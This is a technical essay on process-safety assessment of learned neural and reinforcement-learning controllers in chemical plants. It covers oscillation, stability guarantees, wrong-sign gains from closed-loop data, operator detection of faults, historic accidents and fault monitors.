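Kwak and Hwang attribute the rapid swings of learned controllers to oversensitivity, where a tiny change in the readings produces a large change in the output. Several research groups now train controllers to avoid this. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) penalises differences between one output and the next. The penalty starts at zero and grows during training, so the controller can learn the task first and then learn to do it smoothly. This reduced the paper's oscillation score by an average of 63.2% across five simulated tasks and two learning algorithms, without a loss of performance.

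They also tested it on a real robot arm that had to hold its hand near a target. In simulation, the ordinary policy stayed within 10 cm every time. On the real arm, it swung more than in simulation and succeeded for only 3 of 36 targets, while the smoothed policy succeeded for 26. So a simulation can miss much of the oscillation that appears on real equipment, and smoothing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

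Smoothing helps less when sensors are noisy. For a simulated one-legged robot, it cut the oscillation score from 1.507 to 0.259 with clean readings. When Ahn and colleagues added noise of up to half of each reading's normal variation, the smoothed policy scored 1.429, nearly as high as the ordinary policy without noise. The ordinary policy did much worse under the same noise.

The score is a poor guide for a chemical plant. It multiplies the size of each swing by its frequency, so a valve that swings every ten minutes scores one-sixtieth as much as a valve that makes the same swing every ten seconds. The ten-minute swing is the dangerous one for the reactor above, so a controller could pass a smoothness test and still drive the reactor past 100 °C.

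Smoothing can also go too far. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) warns that a policy smoothed equally under all conditions becomes less able to vary its response where it needs to. In a plant, such a controller might respond too weakly to a real upset.

### Controllers that are stable by design

A controller can be smooth or earn a high reward and still be unstable. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) makes the point about reward for chemical control loops. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained unconstrained neural policies that appeared to keep the system stable in the short simulations used for training. Some became unstable in longer simulations, including one for balancing a pole on a cart, which diverged in runs six times as long as those used in training.

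A slow instability is easy to miss in a test. Suppose a column cycles once an hour and each swing is 1% larger than the last. After two days, the swing is only 1.6 times its original size and may still be hidden by noise. After three weeks, it would be about 150 times as large if nothing limited it. One long test is therefore better than many short ones for finding this fault.

Barbara and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting what the network can do. They start with an ordinary controller that already keeps the system stable. A model predicts each measurement, and the network receives only the difference between the prediction and the reading. They build the network so that its response to any input dies away. Under their assumptions, the combination stays stable whatever weights training or retraining produces.

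The method needs a stabilising controller and a usable model to begin with. No conventional controller could handle the JSR column, so there may be no stabilising controller to start from where learned control is most attractive. The guarantee is also weaker for nonlinear systems with incomplete measurements and unknown disturbances, which include most chemical plants. For these systems, the method still bounds the response to disturbances, but two runs with the same disturbances and different initial states may not converge.

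Other guarantees have different gaps. *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Li, Swensen and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) proves that its controller brings a system into a region around its target, and engineers can choose the region's size. A small, permanent oscillation inside that region would still satisfy the proof. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) needs only a finite amount of data, unlike the earlier results it builds on, which needed an infinite amount, but it guarantees stability only with some probability. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) gives conditions for updating a neural controller without losing stability, but leaves their use during reinforcement learning to future work.

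A HAZOP team can examine the consequence without any of these proofs. In a simulator, an engineer can disconnect the learned controller and switch its outputs between their limits at a range of periods around the plant's own period. If the simulated reactor passes 100 °C, the team can record the consequence and how long a safeguard has to act, which was less than 15 minutes in the example.

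## Would a HAZOP catch a controller that acts in the wrong direction?

A HAZOP will usually cover the end state of a controller that acts in the wrong direction, because the controller drives its valve to one of its limits, which the rows for "fails high" and "fails low" describe. Those rows are worse at showing what triggers the fault, how often it happens and which operator responses still work. Learned controllers also introduce a new cause, since they can learn the wrong direction from ordinary plant records, which can make it look as if more steam cools a column.

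### How an ordinary loop comes to act backwards

A direct-acting controller raises its output when the measurement rises, and a reverse-acting controller lowers it. VisSim's *Air to open/close valves and direction of control action* explains that commercial controllers have a switch for choosing between the two. If the switch is set the wrong way, the loop reinforces errors instead of reducing them.

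The right direction for the controller depends on the valve as well as the process. Control Global's *How valve failure modes interact with controller actions and process loads* uses the example of mixing hot and cold water to a set temperature. The table shows the four possible arrangements.

| Valve the controller moves | If the air supply fails | When the water is too hot, the signal must | Action needed |
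|---|---|---|---|
| Hot water | Valve closes | Fall | Reverse |
| Hot water | Valve opens | Rise | Direct |
| Cold water | Valve closes | Rise | Direct |
| Cold water | Valve opens | Fall | Reverse |

Suppose maintenance staff replace a hot-water valve that closes on air failure with one that opens. When the water gets too hot, the controller lowers its signal as before, but the new valve lets in more hot water. The controller now acts in the wrong direction, although nobody has changed its settings.

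Ian Gibson, answering a reader in Control Global's *Controllers*, advises engineers to follow the whole loop from sensor to valve. He adds that some people hide a mistake by reversing the positioner, the device that moves the valve to match the signal. In another answer on the same page, reverse action means that more output lowers the process variable. An engineer who combined that description with VisSim's definition would set the switch the wrong way.

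These mistakes normally show up soon after someone first puts the loop in automatic. A process whose gain changes sign is harder to catch because the loop works well until conditions change. Suppose a furnace has enough air to burn 10 kg of fuel a minute. An extra kilogram makes the furnace hotter at 8 kg a minute, but at 11 kg it has no air to burn in and cools the furnace slightly. A temperature controller that was correct at 8 kg keeps adding fuel at 11 kg, and the unburnt fuel may explode if air reaches it. Similarly, more steam to a distillation column normally purifies the bottom product but can spoil the separation once the trays flood.

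HAZOP teams normally apply the guide word "reverse" to flow, as when hot liquid runs back through a stopped pump. They rarely apply it to the direction in which a controller responds, although the word seems to cover that too.

None of these articles reports an accident caused by a reversed controller. In the closest documented case, from AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon*, drawings showed that a valve would fail open, but the linkage between its actuator and positioner broke and the valve stayed closed. AIChE points out that the fail position on a drawing typically applies only to a loss of air or power.

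### How routine records hide the true gain

Plants collect most of their data while controllers or operators are correcting upsets. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) notes that plants often record data around the clock but don't always use it to build models, because these corrections complicate the analysis.

The statistician George Box described the problem in *Use and Abuse of Regression* (1966), long before learned controllers existed. In his example, operators raise the pressure of a chemical process whenever it froths. An unmeasured impurity causes the frothing and also lowers the yield, while pressure has no direct effect on yield. If each unit of impurity lowers the yield by 2% and leads operators to add 1 bar (invented figures), the records will show yield falling by 2% per bar. An engineer who trusted these records would lower the pressure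 to raise the yield, and would get more froth instead.

The same thing can reverse the sign of a real effect. Let y be the temperature of a column and u its steam flow, both in scaled units above or below normal. One unit of steam warms the column by one unit, and a disturbance d, such as warmer feed, adds to this:

y = u + d

Operators cut steam by two units for each unit of excess temperature, so u = −2y. Putting this into the first equation gives y = d/3 and u = −2d/3.

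| Disturbance (d) | Steam (u) | Temperature (y) |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | +4 | −2 |
| −3 | +2 | −1 |
| +3 | −2 | +1 |
| +6 | −4 | +2 |

In every record, steam is high when the column is cold. The slope of temperature on steam is −0.5, although the true gain is +1. The operators added steam because the column was cold, but a program given only steam (u) and temperature (y) cannot determine this.

*Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the general result that when disturbances are large compared with any signal added from outside, the estimated process gain approaches minus the inverse of the controller's gain. The operators' rule has a gain of 2, so the estimate is −1/2, which describes their rule and contains no information about the column.

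Checking the model against more records of the same kind doesn't help, because y = −0.5u predicts the temperature perfectly as long as the operators follow their rule. Box returned to this problem in *Quality Quandaries* (1996), warning that a model fitted to routine data may be useful for prediction and still be completely misleading about causes. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds that methods that ignore the feedback can miss the true process even with infinite data.

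Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, fitted an ordinary neural network to past data from a home. People heat buildings when it is cold and cool them when it is hot, so the data contained almost nothing about heating in summer. The network fitted its training data better than the two alternatives in the study, but it predicted higher temperatures with the cooling on than with the heating on.

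How much this threatens a learned controller depends on what it learned. A network trained to copy the operators would learn u = −2y, which acts in the right direction. The danger is greatest when engineers fit a process model to routine records, then use that model to choose the controller's moves or to train the controller in simulation. Yokogawa's column controller learned from a simulator based on design information, so the sign of the simulator's steam gain probably came from physics rather than operators' habits.

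### From an error of 1 to an error of 27

Suppose a controller takes over with the fitted gain of −0.5, and a disturbance makes the column one unit too hot. To lower the temperature by one unit, the controller calculates a steam change of −1 ÷ −0.5 = +2 units. The true gain is +1, so the extra steam warms the column by two units, leaving it three units too hot. In this example, the steam valve can raise or lower the flow by up to 30 units from normal.

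| Correction | Temperature before | Change in steam | Steam after | Temperature after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +2 | +2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | +6 | +8 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | +18 | +26 | 27 |
| 4 | 27 | +54 requested, +4 possible | +30 | 31 |

Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − (true gain ÷ assumed gain), which is 1 − (1 ÷ −0.5) = 3. This factor is always greater than 1 when the two gains have opposite signs, so more cautious tuning only delays reaching the limit. A controller that made a tenth of each calculated move would multiply the error by 1.2 each time and reach the limit after 19 corrections instead of four.

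The last two columns of the table also show the mistake. Steam of 2, 8 and 26 gave temperatures of 3, 9 and 27, so each extra unit of steam raised the temperature by one. The data showed this true gain once the controller stopped following the operators' rule, but by then the column was almost at its limit.

### What deliberate test moves add

Engineers can get the same information safely by making small changes to the steam at times chosen without regard to the column's state. If operators keep their rule but add a test move r, then u = −2y + r. After the operators react, a test move of 3 units raises both steam and temperature by 1 unit, which gives the correct gain of +1.

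The calculation has to use the test moves separately. If engineers simply leave them in the records and fit temperature to steam as before, the slope is

(R − 2D) ÷ (R + 4D)

where R is the variance of the test moves (a measure of their typical size) and D is the variance of the disturbances. The alternative is to work out how temperature varies with the test move, and divide by how steam varies with it. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, gives this ratio as the classic method for data recorded under feedback.

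| Variance of test moves ÷ variance of disturbances | Slope from an ordinary fit | Slope from the ratio, with enough data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | Cannot be calculated |
| 1 | −0.20 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 |
| 10 | +0.57 | +1 |
| 100 | +0.94 | +1 |

When the tests are small, the ordinary fit still has the wrong sign. The ratio is correct for tests of any size, but estimating it from small tests takes a lot of data. If the variance of the tests is a tenth of the variance of the disturbances, 100 independent records give a typical error of about 0.95, nearly as large as the gain. With 10,000 records, the error falls to about 0.1. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses an injected signal in a similar way for processes that change over time, including unstable ones.

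Setpoint changes can serve the same purpose if operators make them for reasons unrelated to upsets. In the Linköping exercise, students receive 10,000 measurements from a loop with a varying setpoint. A model that also describes how the disturbances behave is very close to the true system, while one that ignores this is very different from it. These methods are less exact for neural networks. According to *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026), fitting a nonlinear model to the external signal reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

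A plant may also refuse to run the tests. *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control* (Piche, Keeler and colleagues) describes open-loop tests, which are run with the feedback switched off, as generally well accepted but in most cases impractical across several operating regions. The sign of a model's gain may therefore be correct where engineers tested it but unchecked everywhere else.

### Do "fails high" and "fails low" already cover it?

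The last row of the 27-unit example gives some support to the ordinary worksheet. The steam valve finished at its upper limit, which the worksheet covers as "fails high". If the column had started one unit too cold, the valve would have finished at its lower limit, which is "fails low". The worksheet also allows the safeguards less time, because it assumes a sudden jump, while the wrong-way controller took four corrections to reach the limit. If the plant has a shutdown that works at both limits and doesn't depend on the controller, the team loses little by leaving the controller's direction out of the worksheet.

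A wrong-way controller always pushes the process further in the direction the disturbance has already moved it. Suppose warm feed alone would raise the column temperature by 10 units. If the valve fails fully open with no disturbance, the temperature reaches 30. With the wrong-way controller it reaches 40, because the warm feed is still arriving when the controller opens the valve. A team would be wrong to exclude the warm feed and open valve as double jeopardy, because the first led to the second.

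The assumed failure frequency can be wrong too. Suppose a fitted model has the correct sign at normal feed rates but the wrong sign below 60% of normal, and the plant passes through that range during each of its four startups a year. The controller could then run away four times a year, 40 times the usual LOPA figure of 0.1 per year. Months of good performance at full rate would not show how the controller behaves below 60%.

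The fault also changes which operator actions help. Changing the setpoint does nothing when an output is stuck, but when the controller has the wrong sign, it moves the temperature the wrong way. For example, raising the temperature setpoint by one unit makes the controller cut steam by two, which leaves the column three units below the new setpoint. Raising the setpoint again widens the gap. Switching the controller to manual would stop this if the operator recognised the problem in time. A worksheet that lists "operator adjusts setpoint" as a safeguard against high temperature may therefore be listing an action that raises the temperature further.

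The usual rows therefore give the right valve position, but they can miss the accompanying conditions and lead the team to credit the wrong response. These errors matter a good deal in a plant that relies on its operators. The team can find most of them by taking each disturbance already on the worksheet and asking what would happen if the controller responded in the wrong direction.

### How vendors constrained the sign

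Companies selling neural controllers met this problem about 25 years ago. Piche and colleagues worked for Pavilion Technologies, whose controller combined a neural network for the plant's steady state with a simpler model of how the plant moves between states. By their account, most engineers had ignored historical records, partly because plants had collected them under feedback control. Pavilion used the records anyway and reported more than 50 industrial applications.

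One was a Chevron polyethylene reactor in Texas with seven inputs and five outputs. Pavilion trained the network on two years of records, without step tests. Piche and colleagues report that the controller halved the time needed to change product grades and that unscheduled shutdowns stopped. The plant's grade changes every few days may have helped, because they moved the inputs for commercial reasons and not only in response to upsets.

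Pavilion also let users set upper and lower bounds on the gains. Ordinary training is not designed to get the gains right. According to a patent specification from the European Patent Office, it concentrates on prediction error and gives little or no attention to the slope of the fitted function. *Method and apparatus for training a system model with gain constraints*, a Pavilion patent (Hartman, Piche and Gerules, 2006), describes a program designed to fit the data and respect the gain bounds together, with more weight on the bounds when the network breaks them. The patent claims only that the gains stay "substantially within" the bounds.

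Turner and Guiver, in *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network*, warn that an inverted gain makes valves close when they should open, and object that Hartman's method checks only a tiny sample of the possible inputs. They worked for AspenTech, which sold a competing controller, but the number of possible inputs supports their objection, since seven inputs with ten values each have ten million combinations.

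Their alternative builds the bounds into the shape of the function. One of their examples is

y = log(cosh x) + 1.1x

The function's slope is tanh x + 1.1. Since tanh x lies between −1 and 1, the slope lies between 0.1 and 2.1, and no training data can make it negative. AspenTech reported more than 30 applications in polymer plants. Pavilion kept its approach but added protection outside the network. Process Engineering's *Easy as APC* describes a later version with hard limits on the sign and size of each gain as a failsafe.

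Current research mostly follows the second route and builds the sign into the model. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) describes networks that replace every weight with its absolute value. If the functions between the layers also never decrease, raising an input can never lower an output, whatever the training data contained. Di Natale and colleagues send heating and cooling through a separate linear part of their model and prove that more heating always predicts a warmer room. The constrained model predicted about as well as the ordinary network on data held back from training, and up to 40% better than a simple physics-based model over three days. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) extends the idea to several rooms and suggests that engineers could adapt it to other fields.

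All these guarantees apply to the model, not the plant. If engineers require the furnace model to predict more heat from more fuel, it will be wrong whenever air runs short, and the guarantee will prevent training from correcting it. A gain with the correct sign can also be far too small. If the model's gain is 0.01 and the true gain is 1, the controller makes each correction 100 times too large.

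### Four correct signs and the wrong direction

A controller with two outputs can move both flows the wrong way even if its model has the correct sign for every gain. Turner and Guiver warn that limits on individual gains don't protect a controller when several outputs have nearly proportional effects, because the calculated moves can become enormous. The distillation column is an extreme case.

To raise the light component at the top by one unit without changing the bottom, the correct moves were to increase both reflux and boilup by about 40 units. Suppose a learned model has three of the four gains exactly right but puts the effect of boilup on the top product at −0.900 instead of −0.864, an error of about 4%. The same equations then give a decrease of 95 units in reflux and 94 units in boilup. With the true gains, these moves lower the light component at the top by 2.4 units, leaving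 it 3.4 units below target instead of 1. A smaller requested change would lead to smaller moves in the same wrong direction.

Overestimating that gain by more than about 3% reverses the moves, and few plant tests are that accurate. A team that checked the signs in a table of gains would find nothing wrong. To find this fault, an engineer would have to run the controller on a simulator that doesn't share its model, change one product's setpoint at a time, and check which way both flows move.

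## Can operators be counted on to notice a malfunctioning controller?

Operators will usually notice a controller whose output has stuck at its limit if a separate alarm alerts them in time. They are much less likely to notice a fault that leaves the on-screen readings normal, such as when a loop holds a false reading at its setpoint. A learned controller makes detection harder because it moves several flows at once, and operators may not know what a correct move looks like. The control-room experiments described below tested AI that advises people about plant faults, so they don't measure how often people catch a faulty AI controller.

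### How "operator observation" gets onto a worksheet

When a HAZOP team has no other safeguard to list, it can nearly always write "operator observation", since most plants have someone watching a screen. Feltoe does this several times in his examples, but he often adds that he doubts it would work.

| Cause | What people are supposed to notice | Feltoe's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Feed flow reads high, so the feed valve closes | Low temperature at the top of the column | None |
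| Feed flow reads low, so the feed valve opens | Column temperatures; laboratory analysis of the product | The analysis comes "too late" |
| Tray temperature reads high, so the heating falls | Butane escaping from the storage vent; laboratory analysis | Seeing the vent is "unlikely" |
| Level in a separator reads high, so the vessel runs low | Cavitation in the pump (vapour bubbles that make it rattle) | "Not considered likely" |
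| High-level switch on a feed tank fails | The tank overflowing | "Not considered likely" |

Without these remarks, someone reading the worksheet later could assume every row is protected. The rows also depend on people being in different places. An operator can read a column temperature in the control room, but someone has to be near the pump to hear it rattle. In the last row, the walled area around the tank overflows too unless someone stops the feed within 20 minutes.

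### What LOPA demands before it credits an operator

LOPA gives an operator credit for responding to something specific, usually an alarm. The alarm must not depend on whatever caused the problem, the operator must know what to do, and there must be enough time to do it. For a well-designed system, HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that the operator fails to act correctly. The lowest probability it allows is 0.01, and only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps checking them.

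If a company claims that the alarm and operator have a probability of failure on demand below 0.1, they become part of a safety-related system. For such systems, HSE refers to guidance from EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users. The alarm should be independent of the process control system and stay in view while it is active. The written response should be "simple, obvious and invariant", and the company should state and verify the operator's workload.

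The Process Improvement Institute insists that companies test human responses before crediting them, and reports that most of the companies it deals with have no programme for this. To show with 95% confidence that operators fail less than one time in ten, a plant would need 29 successful drills in a row. To show that they fail less than one time in a hundred, it would need 299. Operators who expect a drill may also do better than they would on an ordinary shift.

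The time available for an operator to respond starts at the alarm, which may come long after the fault. Suppose the settling tank from earlier sections has a separate alarm that sounds when 10 m³ of space remains. An operator then needs 20 minutes to reach the tank and close a manual valve on the inlet.

| Fault | Net filling rate | Time left after the alarm | Space needed at the alarm for a 20-minute response |
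|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet valve fully open | 30 m³ an hour | 20 minutes | 10 m³ |
| Outlet valve shut | 40 m³ an hour | 15 minutes | 13 m³ |
| Both | 70 m³ an hour | 9 minutes | 23 m³ |

The tank normally has 30 m³ of spare space. To allow 20 minutes for the joint fault, the alarm would have to sound when only 7 m³ of that space had filled, and ordinary swings in level might then set it off. Sending someone to the tank also puts that person in danger. When the response to an alarm is to go to the area, the Process Improvement Institute tells analysts to assume someone is present if the release happens.

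IEC 61511 separately limits the credit for protections inside the BPCS. Each can be credited with reducing the frequency of an accident by at most a factor of ten. A team may count two of them, but only one if the BPCS caused the event. The Process Improvement Institute adds that two BPCS loops count as separate protections only if they have their own sensors, input cards, processors, output cards and valves. They may share the backplane, the board that the cards plug into. A BPCS function that duplicates one in the safety system gets no credit when the BPCS is the cause.

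The institute also lets a team count each work group, such as an operating shift, only once in a scenario. Suppose a learned controller in the BPCS opens the tank's inlet valve 0.1 times a year. The worksheet lists three safeguards that each fail one time in ten: an alarm with an operator response, an automatic BPCS action that closes the valve, and routine observation by the same operator. The safety system fails one time in a hundred. Multiplying everything gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000001 overfills a year. The rules allow only one of the three safeguards to count, so the correct figure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overfills a year, a hundred times higher.

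### A vessel that empties while the screen looks normal

Feltoe's separator removes liquid from gas, and a level controller sets the speed of the pump that takes the liquid away. If the level transmitter reads too high, the controller pumps out liquid until the false reading returns to the setpoint.

Suppose the vessel holds 10 m³, the setpoint is 50%, and 10 m³ of liquid enters each hour. The transmitter suddenly starts reading 40 percentage points too high. The displayed level jumps to 90%, the pump speeds up and removes an extra 4 m³, and the reading returns to 50%. The true level is now 10%. Outflow matches inflow again, so the pump is back at its normal speed. On a trend chart, the fault looks like a disturbance that the controller handled well.

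If the same error builds up over a week (168 hours), the extra 4 m³ raises the outflow by about 0.24%. Flow meters accurate to 1% wouldn't show it.

| Transmitter reads too high by | Level on the screen | True level | Pump speed once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% | Normal |
| 20 points | 50% | 30% | Normal |
| 40 points | 50% | 10% | Normal |
| 50 points | 50% | Empty | Normal, on paper |
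| 60 points | 60% | Empty | Maximum |

With a slow drift, the screen shows no lasting deviation until the vessel is empty. A low-level alarm on the same transmitter never sounds. Feltoe's example has a separate low-level switch that trips the pump. With a trip point of 15%, the switch would act when the error reached 35 percentage points. He warns that gas can eventually flow backwards once the pump stops, so the trip doesn't end the scenario.

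Any loop with integral action can hide a fault until its output runs out of range, as the steam loop did with the fouled reboiler. Suppose a reactor's cooling valve is normally 50% open, the heat it removes is proportional to its opening, and the cooling system loses 1% of its original capacity every minute. The valve is 80% open after 37.5 minutes and fully open after 50, and the reactor temperature stays normal until then. Operators naturally watch the temperature because it can hurt them, but the valve opening shows the fault earlier. An alarm at 80% open would give them 12.5 minutes before the loop lost control.

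The illustrative learned column controller has no integral action, so it hid only part of its sensor's error. A learned controller that receives accumulated errors as an input could hide all of it.

### Accidents in which operators had false or confusing information

At the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, petrol was filling a 6-million-litre tank on the night of 10 December 2005. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British agencies that regulate major hazards, states that the level display stopped changing at 03:05, although petrol was still arriving. By 05:37 the tank was overflowing. The vapour exploded shortly after 06:01 and injured more than 40 people.

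The supervisors therefore had about two and a half hours to notice that the level reading had frozen. At the 550 m³ an hour it delivered earlier in the night, the pipeline would fill nearly a quarter of the tank in that time. But the supervisors relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was getting full, and all three level alarms used the frozen reading. The screen could show only one tank fully at a time, and this tank's window was at or near the back of a stack. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the filling, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in position, and nobody at the site knew that the padlock mattered.

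The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, or about once a week. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre puts the number at 14 to 19. People noticed many of these failures, and supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle. The share they missed may not be far from the 0.1 that LOPA assumes for operators. But a person who misses one fault in ten will miss one about every ten weeks if the fault occurs weekly. The comparison is rough, because most of these faults would not have caused an overflow and the count may leave out some that nobody saw. Still, how often the supervisors had to catch a fault may have mattered as much as how alert they were.

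The Buncefield accident shows that alarms offer no protection when they rely on the sensor that has failed. It gives no evidence about how people respond to strange control moves, because no controller moved the valves wrongly.

A reading that moves can mislead people even more. On 23 March 2005, a distillation tower at BP's Texas City refinery flooded during a restart. Hydrocarbons escaped from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 workers and injuring 180, according to *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005) reports that a high-level alarm sounded about ten hours before the explosion. From 7:30 a.m. until the explosion at 1:20 p.m., the level indicator wrongly showed the level falling back towards normal. Several other alarms failed to sound.

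An operator who saw the early alarm and then almost six hours of apparent recovery had reason to think the problem was over. A check for frozen readings would have missed the fault, because the reading was changing. CSB found that the tower should not have been started up with its level indicator, level alarm and a control valve already faulty. The case is therefore better evidence about running with known defects than about detecting a new one. A learned controller that used such a reading would have received the same false information as the operator.

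Even a working alarm may not be enough to prevent an accident. Leveson, Stringfellow and Thomas, in *STAMP-Based Analysis of SBS Tank 731 Overflow Accident*, re-examine a refinery accident in which an acid tank overflowed and released sulphur dioxide. The control-room operator had opened a valve to send acid to the tank, but a broken flow meter showed no flow. He later closed the valve but had no way to confirm that it had shut. At 09:37 a high-level alarm sounded correctly. He acknowledged it, and about a minute and a half later someone disabled it. The tank appears to have overflowed at 09:50.

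The operator believed that nothing was flowing and that liquid was just "tickling" the sensor. A second level transmitter had been erratic for well over a year, other work was distracting him, and no alarm on the unit was rated critical. He had 13 minutes to act on an alarm that was independent of the flow meter, but it contradicted his understanding of the plant. A learned controller could create a similar conflict if one alarm sounded while most of the screen looked normal.

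Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion there in July 1994, or one every 2.4 seconds on average. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes, along with screens that gave no overview of the process and a control valve that was shut when the control system indicated it was open. The staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

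One learned controller that moves ten valves wrongly could push many variables past their alarm limits within minutes. The Milford Haven accident shows how badly people cope with that many alarms. But the plant had an ordinary control system, so we can't infer from the accident how often a learned controller would set off so many.

### What operators would compare a learned controller with

An operator can check a temperature loop by seeing whether the steam valve opens when the column is too cold. No such check on a single temperature works for the illustrative learned controller, which adds steam when only the upper tray warms and cuts steam when both trays warm. An operator who watched only the upper temperature would see the same reading lead to opposite moves, both of them correct.

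Operators may not notice the malfunction from the products either, because some joint moves fill the column with liquid and vapour while leaving the compositions almost unchanged. People who have run the column by hand for years might still sense that something was wrong. The ENEOS operators who phoned to ask about stopping the controller never had to take over, according to their manager, so their suspicions seem to have been false alarms.

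Operators can learn from false alarms of this kind to leave a controller alone. Suppose a learned controller makes a harmful error once in ten years and a correct move that looks wrong once a week. Over ten years, operators would see about 520 false alarms and one harmful error. If they stop the controller every time, the plant loses most of the controller's benefit, but if they learn to trust it, they will probably leave it running during the harmful error too.

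A written rule such as "stop the controller if steam exceeds 105% of normal" can help, because the operator then doesn't have to judge whether the controller's move was clever or wrong. But someone has to know the right limit, which on the column depends on the reflux and the feed.

### Taking over several valves at once

Switching a single PID loop to manual gives the operator one valve to manage while the other loops keep running, but switching off a learned controller can leave the operator with every valve it was moving. "Switch to manual" may satisfy EEMUA's call for a simple and invariant response, but the operator's next steps depend on where the controller left each valve.

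On the distillation column, an operator can make things worse even with correct moves by making them one at a time. Suppose the controller has raised both reflux and boilup by 10%. The flow balance from the earlier section gives the products per 100 units of feed.

| State of the column | Top product | Bottom product |
|---|---|---|
| Controller switched off, both flows still 10% high | 55 | 45 |
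| Operator returns only reflux to normal | 82 | 18 |
| Operator returns only boilup to normal | 23 | 77 |
| Both flows back to normal | 50 | 50 |

The column starts near its normal product rates and ends at them, but if the operator pauses partway for long enough that the column settles, far too much liquid goes to one end. Lowering both flows together in steps of 1% keeps the top product between about 50 and 58 units. The operator would need to know this beforehand, because fixing the flows separately would look right from the screen.

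Taking over only one flow is risky because the network would continue to set the other, and it may never have trained with a person controlling half of the column. Its response could be outside its training data. Adjusting a setpoint instead of taking over can also push the process further from normal if the controller acts in the wrong direction.

Operators need more time when they have more outputs to correct. If an operator needs three minutes to recognise the fault and two minutes to correct each valve, the full response takes five minutes for one valve and 17 for seven. In the earlier example of a reactor driven by a switching controller, the temperature passed 100 °C within 15 minutes.

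Operators also need practice. At the ENEOS plant, they used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, but after more than four years of learned control, some of the people on shift may have done it rarely or never. Regular manual running would keep up the skill but lose some of the steam savings. Plants with ordinary loops in reserve could switch to those instead, if the loops can hold the process. They couldn't on the ENEOS column.

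### What control-room experiments measured

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI advice helped 47 participants respond to faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had a recommendation system that identified the deviation and suggested a procedure with specific control values, and the other group did not. The researchers collected questionnaires, eye-tracking data, smartwatch measurements and simulator logs. They report that, in the scenarios they tested, the system reduced perceived workload and increased situational awareness, meaning people's grasp of what the plant was doing.

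Abbas and colleagues also summarise an experiment with 32 graduate students whose backgrounds resembled those of new nuclear plant operators. Software that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event cut both errors and decision time by 25%.

These results support giving operators better information, but in both experiments the fault was in the plant and the AI was meant to help. A HAZOP team needs to know what happens when the AI is at fault. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a wrong recommendation, or by letting a learned controller respond to a biased sensor, and counting how many people intervene in time.

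Testing a LOPA figure would also require many more participants. Among 24 people, a failure probability of 0.1 would produce about two failures and a probability of 0.2 about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The design of the formaldehyde system suggests that it could miss some false readings. Its reinforcement-learning part earns more reward the closer the readings are to their setpoints, so it would not detect a false reading that sits exactly at its setpoint, as the level reading does in Feltoe's separator. The system's probabilistic model, which the researchers built from physical equations and expert knowledge, might detect the error if it had the right measurements.

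Abbas and colleagues propose an extended version that could offer to take over the recovery when it predicts that the operator will probably fail. This could help an overloaded operator. But a LOPA could not credit the operator and the AI with catching each other's errors unless the two had separate information.

### Faults that software can catch

Noticing some faults takes little human judgement. Software can easily detect an output that has reached its limit or stopped changing, and plants already use alarms for both. These alarms work well for the classic failures but less well for a learned controller that normally holds an output at its limit, as the best one in the Industrial Benchmark study did.

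Comparing two measurements catches more faults. Feltoe notes that plants now commonly fit two level transmitters, one for control and one for protection. In the separator whose reading drifts by 40 points in a week, an alarm on a 5-point difference between the transmitters would sound after 21 hours, when the true level would still be 45%.

The COMAH Competent Authority points out that later versions of the gauge system used at Buncefield could raise an alarm when the level didn't agree with the filling data. If such an alarm had allowed ten minutes for the level to change, it would have sounded at about 03:15, more than two hours before the overflow. But it would have needed a reliable flow measurement, and the supervisors couldn't see the flow rate in that pipeline. A tank that was filling and supplying road tankers at the same time could also have a steady level without any malfunction.

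A more advanced monitor runs a simple model of the plant alongside the real plant and compares their responses. If the steam flow increases and the model predicts a warmer column, an unchanged temperature reading suggests a bad sensor or a stuck valve. This kind of monitor can miss a bad decision by the controller. If a learned controller adds too little steam for a cold feed, the column cools as the model predicts, so the monitor finds no mismatch.

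To catch bad decisions, the monitor has to compare the controller's output with a reference, such as the steam flow calculated from a heat balance. The alarm threshold is hard to choose. Suppose the output and the reference normally differ by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1%, the monitor checks once a minute, and the column floods when steam is 5% too high.

| Monitor | Alarm when the difference exceeds | False alarms |
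|---|---|---|
| Single readings | 3% | About four a day |
| Single readings | 5% | About one in three years |
| Average of ten readings | 1.6% | No more than about one in three years |

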